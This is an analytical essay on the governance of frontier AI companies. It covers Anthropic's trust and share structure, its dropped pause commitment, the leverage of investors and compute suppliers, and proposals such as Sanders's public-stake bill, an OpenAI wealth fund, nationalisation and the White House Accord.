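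Anthropic's founders decide by majority how to vote the 50.1% share. If they have no majority, the votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Control is less personal than at Meta because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs three other founders to agree with him. It could become more concentrated as founders leave, since two people could direct the 50.1% if only three remained. If fewer than three remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share lapses, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

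The trust has five seats, one vacant. Its members are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. They are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is a fair criticism of its expertise, but in a crisis, being able to recognise a dishonest manager may be more useful than being able to read a safety evaluation.

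The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can replace directors until a majority of the board is willing to dismiss him. They have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to find directors who agreed and appoint them before the release.

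Anthropic said in 2023 that most changes to its trust would need the trustees' agreement, but that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without it. Under the arrangements for the 2026 share sale, founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi. Employees vote through a special class of shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

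The people the trust oversees can therefore remove its power if they agree among themselves. They need employees' support, which is some protection because employees might refuse to help the founders escape supervision. But OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive, and Anthropic's employees also own stock that a cautious board could make less valuable.

Once the founders' share lapses, the trust will become much more powerful. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover harder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trustees choose their own successors, so five people whom no outsider elected could control one of the world's most valuable companies indefinitely, though they would have no shares to profit from.

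### The promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan argued that it would not help anyone for the company to stop while competitors carried on. He may be right, since a pause by a careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when keeping it would let a competitor get ahead.

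The policy let the board approve changes after consulting the trust. Nobody outside the company had a contractual right to the pause, and the trust's only effective way to object would have been to replace directors. Its appointees did not yet have a board majority, which they gained in April when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

California law offered limited help. Since January 2026 it has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Anthropic had also written a separate document to comply with the law, and it described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

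Shareholders could in theory have sued the directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. At an unlisted company, Delaware law allows this only if they own at least 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's valuation that month meant about $7.6 billion worth. Since the company listed in November, $2 million of shares has been enough. But the law still protects directors who made an informed, disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve, and Kaplan's argument would probably meet that test. People whom an unsafe model might harm cannot bring this kind of suit unless they own enough shares.

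When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This sounds stronger than the February policy, but thezvi interprets the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. If the promise proved misleading, investors who lost money could sue for damages, but a court would be unlikely to order a pause.

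### Restraint or self-rule

Anthropic's trust gives people with no financial interest in the company a lawful way to remove its chief executive, a power nobody has at Meta. At OpenAI, Kolter's committee can stop a release even if it would be profitable. Such bodies can question managers and see plans before a model exists, so they can also act on risks that no regulator has heard of. They may influence a company without using their powers, as the golden share seems to have done at U.S. Steel.

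A company that binds itself voluntarily can also loosen the terms later. OpenAI tried to end its charity's control once competition had made that control a disadvantage, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause for a similar reason. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether trustees and directors who rarely use their powers are influential or simply compliant.

State attorneys general can enforce conditions on OpenAI, but the people who oversee the company are not separate enough from those they oversee. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, but the company has not agreed with any public official on conditions that protect the trustees' powers. A company with both separate trustees like Anthropic's and legally supervised conditions like OpenAI's would be harder to persuade to abandon its commitments. Even then, the attorneys general could enforce only what the company had originally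 agreed to.

### Money without votes

Some of the world's richest companies and states have invested in AI companies without getting much say over who runs them.

| Investor | Money invested | Say over directors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; up to $5 billion promised to Anthropic that November | Appoints none at OpenAI |
| Amazon | $50 billion committed to OpenAI; Anthropic stock worth over $100 billion | Appoints none at OpenAI; its Anthropic stock has no general vote |
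| Google | Anthropic stock worth over $100 billion | That stock has no general vote |
| SoftBank | About 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025; $30 billion more committed in 2026 | Appoints none |
| Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company | $3 billion in xAI, due to become SpaceX shares | Too few votes to matter |

The values of the Anthropic stakes come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and are based on the offer price of $83 a share. Amazon and Google normally cannot vote their stock, which gains votes only when they sell it to an unrelated buyer. That buyer would still face the founders' 50.1% of the votes.

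Humain's $3 billion investment made it a significant minority shareholder in xAI, according to Nairametrics. But at the valuations used when SpaceX bought xAI, that amount is only about a quarter of 1% of the combined company. Investors from the United Arab Emirates have also joined OpenAI's latest funding round, and the state funds of Abu Dhabi and Qatar have invested in Anthropic.

A state can gain influence over a company that expects to need more of its money. In a July 2025 message to staff, published by WIRED, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf states "soft power" over the company. He wanted to accept their money anyway and refuse any conditions. Gulf governments also have influence over the data centres they host. OpenAI is working with Emirati partners on a very large one in Abu Dhabi, where the local government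 controls the police and the electricity. The US government, which might take a stake in OpenAI, has the same kind of power over nearly all of the leading American companies' operations.

### The suppliers' hold

Anthropic's largest outside shareholders also sell it computing power. Under a deal announced in November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent, were among the companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one. As part of its recapitalisation, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft.

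By late 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It owes $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, according to thezvi. Suppliers with such contracts can decide whether to offer Anthropic more capacity, which it expects to need, and on what terms, though they cannot tell it what to train. Google has a further reason to demand tougher terms because it sells competing models.

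Suppliers depend on their customer too. If Amazon stopped serving Anthropic, it would lose one of its largest contracts and reduce the value of its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic also spreads its purchases among several companies, so no single supplier can easily shut it down. The suppliers therefore have less power than the size of their contracts suggests, at least while they compete with one another.

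The contracts may discourage a pause more than the suppliers do. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. It could afford to stop training for a while, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale and could keep selling its existing models. But customers would start to leave for better models, while most of the payments would still be due. If the trust appointed new directors to order a long pause, the company would still be bound by the same contracts.

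## Public stakes and nationalisation as ways to govern AI companies

Trusts and charities restrain an AI company only while its insiders and the law leave their powers in place. Some politicians and AI companies want the public to own part of the industry instead. Their proposals differ most in whether the public would get money, votes or both.

| Proposal | What the public would get | Who would decide what the companies do | Position in early December 2026 |
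|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, S. 4825 | Half the shares of every large AI company | A federal commission with half the votes, alongside the other shareholders | In the Senate; lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Perhaps 5% of each leading AI company | Not settled | Talks with the White House, no published terms |
| A dividend paid from taxes | Cash | The people who control the companies now | An idea in policy papers |
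| Britain's sovereign AI fund | Investments in start-ups | Mostly the start-ups' owners, depending on each deal | Launched in 2026 with £500 million |
| Full nationalisation | Everything | The government | Support from some commentators |

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The tax would therefore apply to chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic.

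A company would pay by issuing the government one new share for each existing share, which would give the government half the company. It would have to do this separately for each class of share, so the government would also get half the votes. The bill would make Meta split off its AI business within 90 days. If the new company kept Meta's share classes, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 61% to about 30%, and the government would have 50%.

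If every shareholder voted, a government with half the votes could block decisions but not make them alone. In practice, some shareholders never vote. If a tenth of the other votes went unused, the government would have 50 of every 95 votes cast, enough to choose the directors.

The same rule could disable existing safeguards. Read literally, the bill would make Anthropic give the government a duplicate of the share that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board, and the trustees could then not elect anyone without the government's agreement. OpenAI's charity might have the same problem with the special shares that let it appoint directors.

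An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the government's shares and choose its directors. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and the companies' solvency. The directors it chose could put those goals ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for doing so. This would protect a director who votes to delay a dangerous model, but it would also make it much harder to bring revealing suits like the one over Intel's shares.

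Supporters mainly want the voting power. "The American people must have the ability to slow it down," Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office. A commission with half the votes could stop a release at a board meeting, while an agency might spend years writing a rule.

The bill would still leave three gaps for ordinary regulation to fill. The commission may not use its votes at competing companies in ways that coordinate how they compete. This sensibly guards against a government-run cartel, but it might also prevent the commission from delaying every company's next model, which is the clearest use for a public veto. The bill also misses a laboratory that builds a very capable system but sells little, because the threshold depends on revenue. Finally, shares in American companies give no control over Chinese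 developers, whereas a law can at least restrict the use of foreign models in the United States.

### Who would control the commissioners

The president would appoint the seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four, including the chair, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms and could not own shares in the companies.

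These rules give Congress more influence than it has over most agencies. The bill sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could submit one name and leave the president little choice. But one party often leads both chambers, as the Democrats will in 2027, and a leader could still meet the party limit by choosing compliant members of the other party.

Under the bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The same words protected members of the Federal Trade Commission, as National Law Review notes, until the Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, 11 days after Sanders introduced his bill.

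The commissioners could argue that they only vote shares and so exercise no executive power, which is the only exception the Court left. That argument looks weak because the commission sits inside the Treasury and uses federal property to promote public safety. A court would probably strike down the commissioners' protection from dismissal and leave the rest of the commission standing. A president who disliked its votes could then dismiss the members who cast them, but he would still have to choose replacements from the lists and get them through the Senate. He might take his time, although the bill gives him 30 days to nominate someone once he has a list. The bill sets no quorum, so the remaining commissioners could presumably carry on.

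This is the most serious objection to S. 4825, because the commission was designed for a legal system that ended that month. The bill could now give a president effective control of half the votes at every large American AI company. Supporters can reply that the commission must publish its votes every quarter, and that the companies' present controllers answer to nobody. Both points are true, but as with Norway's fund, published votes would not reveal private instructions. Non-voting shares would remove the danger, but they would also remove the public veto that supporters want.

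### Five per cent of OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested giving the government equity in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. In April 2026 the company proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in a range of long-term assets and share the returns with citizens. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's executives had suggested that each leading American AI company put 5% of its equity into a vehicle like Alaska's oil fund (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). The deal might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether other companies supported it.

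The reports do not say whether the shares would carry votes. At 5% this would hardly matter, because the holder could neither win a vote nor block one, so the proposal could not replace safety rules. It offers money, but not very much at this size. OpenAI raised $15 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, as Sanders's would, each person would get about $9 a year.

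Sanders's fund is far larger. His office values it at $7 trillion, which would allow a yearly payment of just over $1,000 per person. But the bill bars payments that would require selling shares, so the cash would have to come mostly from dividends. For the fund to receive $350 billion a year, companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, because the other shareholders would receive an equal amount. OpenAI could contribute nothing for now, because its operating loss in the third quarter was slightly larger than its revenue of about $10 billion.

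President Trump likes the idea of public stakes but has not committed to a design. In June he said that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become "a partner" in the companies. In February 2025 he had issued *Executive Order 14196*, which ordered a plan for a national wealth fund. The order gave few details of how the fund would operate, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned of corruption because Trump was then dismantling oversight bodies. His administration has since acquired its stakes one deal at a time, without a fund or a vote in Congress.

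In late November, Trump said of taking a stake in Nvidia, "Maybe I should do it," and added that it was probably not too late, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*. He had not raised the idea with the company by 1 December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia did not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). The government also can't convert grants into shares as it did at Intel, because Nvidia has received no comparable grants.

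Trump's reservation was that someone might accuse the government of insider trading. The concern is reasonable, because the government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China and so would know before other investors about decisions that move the share price. It would also lose money on its Nvidia holding whenever it tightened those export rules. Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

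A government can share the gains from AI without owning stakes in AI companies. Anthropic has suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI, but the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) also lists proposals for tax reform and a basic income. A dividend paid from taxes would not change who controls the companies, replace safety rules, or give the government a reason to favour one company over another. But a later Congress can repeal a tax more easily than it can give back shares.

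Britain's fund aims to support domestic start-ups and make the country less dependent on foreign AI. Its £500 million (about $675 million) would buy roughly 0.05% of OpenAI. The fund could help Britain keep its own AI supplier, but to set safety rules for American models, Britain would still have to legislate or bargain with the companies.

### What a safety rule costs a public shareholder

Suppose the government considers a safety rule that would reduce OpenAI's value by 10%, perhaps by delaying its next model. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, shareholders would lose $125 billion in total.

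| | 5% public stake | 50% public stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the rule | $62.5 billion | $625 billion |
| Loss from the rule | $6.25 billion | $62.5 billion |
| Loss per American | about $18 | about $184 |

A shareholder also gains from rules that reduce the risk of an accident ruining the company. To see when that gain is enough, suppose the rule removes a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out OpenAI and do $2 trillion of damage to everyone else. The figures below are expected values and, apart from the valuation, are invented.

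- The rule costs the company $125 billion.
- It saves the company 0.05 × $1.25 trillion = $62.5 billion.
- It saves everyone else 0.05 × $2 trillion = $100 billion.

The country gains $37.5 billion from the rule, but the shareholders lose $62.5 billion. A public fund with half the shares would lose about $31 billion, so managers who cared only about returns would oppose the rule. A public stake therefore gives officials a reason to prevent accidents that would hurt the company, but too little reason to prevent accidents that would mostly hurt other people.

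For a small stake, the conflict is less serious than it looks, because the government already regulates companies while taxing their profits, at a federal rate of 21%. If OpenAI eventually paid that rate on all its profits, the same fall in value would cost the Treasury about $33 billion in future taxes, five times the loss on a 5% stake.

A stake changes which companies the government wants to succeed. If a rule drives OpenAI's customers to a rival, the government can collect the taxes from the rival instead, but it still loses money on its OpenAI shares. Once OpenAI is listed, officials would see that loss in the share price within minutes, and voters might see it in their dividend. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut residents' payments from the state's oil fund by about half. The cut made him unpopular, and his successor won office in 2018 promising to restore the payments. A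 president who backed a costly safety rule under Sanders's bill might face similar anger across the country.

American nuclear power offers a precedent for this conflict. After 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's nuclear material and most of the plants that made it. From 1954 it also had to encourage private nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics said it neglected safety to help the industry grow, and in 1974 Congress moved safety regulation to a separate body.

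Public ownership doesn't reliably make an operator more careful. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental laws more often and were less likely to face penalties. Most of them belonged to local governments, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of a federal minority stake, but it counts against the assumption that a nationalised AI company could do without an outside regulator.

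The conflict is a reason to separate the government's financial stake from its power over decisions. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for publicly held non-voting shares and for golden shares that carry a veto when public safety is at risk. An official who held only a veto would have no financial reason to hold back from using it, whether to protect the public or to punish a company that had criticised the president. The choice between a veto and a large shareholding depends partly on whether one fears government inaction or abuse of power more. Written reasons and court review, as with Belgium's golden shares, would reduce the risk of abuse without bringing back the risk of inaction.

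### Takings, rivals and favourites

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Sanders's bill offers no compensation, and the Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court. Its defenders can argue that the levy is a tax and therefore not a taking, but the company must pay it with a specific asset. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed raisin growers compensation for the part of their crop it required them to hand over. That requirement was not a tax, so the case doesn't settle whether the levy is a taking, but it would give the companies a respectable argument. A tax payable in cash would be safer in court but would give the public no votes in the companies.

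American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that the bill overrides the board and shareholder votes a company usually needs before it can issue new shares. That is true, but the tax could not work otherwise, because no board would agree to it voluntarily. A stronger objection is that the bill discourages start-ups from growing. A start-up with $199 million in AI revenue owes nothing, but if its revenue rose slightly, its owners would lose half the company. Some would stop growing or sell to a larger firm before that happened.

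The "one-time" tax would also continue after the first payment. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to issue the same number to the government for free. New investors would insist on shares worth what they paid, so the existing private owners would bear the cost. If the bill had been in force in March 2026, when OpenAI raised $122 billion, about $61 billion would have moved from those owners to the fund. The tax would hurt companies that depend on selling shares, including most of the newest competitors, more than companies that can fund themselves from profits.

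R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that the bill would deter innovation and give China the lead in AI. Sanders could accept part of this, because he wants the power to slow the industry down. The disagreement is about what a slower American industry would achieve. The United States would lose influence over how the most capable systems turn out if Chinese developers kept going, but some of the pressure on everyone would ease if those developers were racing mainly to keep up. Neither side has good evidence about which would happen.

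Favouritism is a stronger objection to small stakes than to large ones. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a government with shares is like a referee with a stake in the teams. If only OpenAI gave up 5%, officials would gain when OpenAI won a contract that might have gone to Anthropic. If every leading company contributed the same percentage, as OpenAI suggests, most of that problem would disappear among the contributors. But the government would then share an interest with all of them against newcomers and free open models, which contribute nothing to the fund.

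The companies have their own reasons to want the government as a shareholder. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* argues that a stake would shield OpenAI from regulation and make a public rescue more likely if its spending went wrong. This motive is a guess, since Altman says he wants the public to share the gains and the government should not bail out AI companies, but the incentive exists whatever he intends. Sanders's bill forbids the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but it could not stop Congress from using other money to do so, and a Congress whose voters received AI dividends would be tempted.

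### Nationalisation and a single national project

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should take over AI companies completely, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave in the hands of oligarchs. When readers took this for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he meant expropriation and would give the owners "$20 and bus fare". The Constitution would require more compensation than that. A court would probably start from the market price, and OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth over $3 trillion in November.

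Nationalisation has benefits that no minority stake offers. It would end private owners' power over AI, remove investors' pressure to release models early, and let a government halt dangerous training by ordering its own employees to stop. But that order would have to come from the same officials who wanted the system for the army or for economic growth, and no outside owner would be left to sue them.

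A government could nationalise several companies and keep them separate, as France did with its banks in 1982. Some people who worry about China prefer to combine them. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

The case for a single project rests mainly on security and coordination. When several private laboratories hold similar secrets, the least careful can give away the others' advantage to foreign spies. A single project could use military security everywhere, and it could pause without losing ground to a domestic competitor. Anthropic cited fear of falling behind competitors as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, and antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree on a slowdown.

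Both gains have limits. A spy who got into the single project would find everything in one place, and Soviet agents did get into the Manhattan Project. Pausing would still be hard if the government thought China was close behind, and an openly military project might persuade China to speed up. A government could also get part of the security without a merger by setting strict standards for the laboratories and helping them comply.

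Merging AI companies into a single government project would remove rival centres of power. Today an engineer who thinks her employer is training a model to serve one politician can resign and work for a competitor, and a newspaper that one AI company refuses to serve can go to another. With a single project, the engineer would have to move abroad to stay in her field, if secrecy laws let her, and the newspaper would depend on a supplier run by the government it reports on. The project's leaders would also have exclusive access to the best systems, which makes a coup easier.

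Congress can oversee a single project only if its members learn what the project can do. Supporters can point to congressional oversight of the armed forces as a model, but Harry Truman first heard details of the atomic bomb when he became president, although he had led the Senate's investigation of military spending and then served as vice-president. Rival companies are an imperfect source of information about one another, but they have the expertise to notice an unexpected advance and a commercial reason to mention it.

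Kim's column describes a public alternative that would operate alongside private companies. In the 1920s Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for a government dam and factories at Muscle Shoals in Alabama, and the site later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). A modern equivalent of the TVA might own data centres and develop models for defence or fusion research. The government would gain its own experts and, as supporters of the TVA had hoped, a way to check private companies' claims. It would still need safety rules for private models because this arrangement would not give it a veto over them.

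### Control without a stake

In June 2026 the US government influenced who could use the most advanced American models, though it owned no share in either company that made them. It placed export controls on Anthropic's best models and lifted them at the end of the month after negotiations, according to Anthropic. The White House also asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to an unnamed source. Ziady reports that government scrutiny delayed releases at both companies.

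This is strong evidence that a government does not need to own a company to act quickly on matters the law did not foresee. The government did in weeks what Sanders wants a commission to do through company boards. However, it could only restrict access. Export controls do not let officials choose a company's research or replace its managers, and OpenAI could in principle have refused a request.

The episode also suggests that regulation is not always easier to challenge than an owner's instruction. American law exempts export controls from the usual public consultation and from most of the usual court review. A company that wants controls lifted has to negotiate with the officials who imposed them, and outsiders learn little about the terms. A safety law with published tests and a right of appeal would take longer to write, but companies would know what it required, and it would be harder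 for a president to relax it for a friend.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with no legal force. Each developer agreed to have outside evaluators inside its laboratories, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column arguing for the accord over years of rulemaking. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

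The accord may do more for safety than a 5% stake. Evaluators inside a laboratory can find out what a model does before its release, which a small shareholder has no right to know. The accord also avoids giving the government a financial interest in the company. It can support safety rules by producing the information needed to write good ones. But it would weaken them if Congress took it as a reason not to legislate, because the accord gives evaluators no power to stop the release of a model they find dangerous.

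The column proposes a second accord in which developers would use at most a quarter of their computing power to build better AI and devote the rest to customers and researchers. The evaluators could check compliance, so the government would need no new agency or rule. Such agreements could therefore reach into business decisions that owners normally make. Although no court would enforce the limit, a company that ignored it would embarrass the administration it relies on for export approvals and federal contracts.
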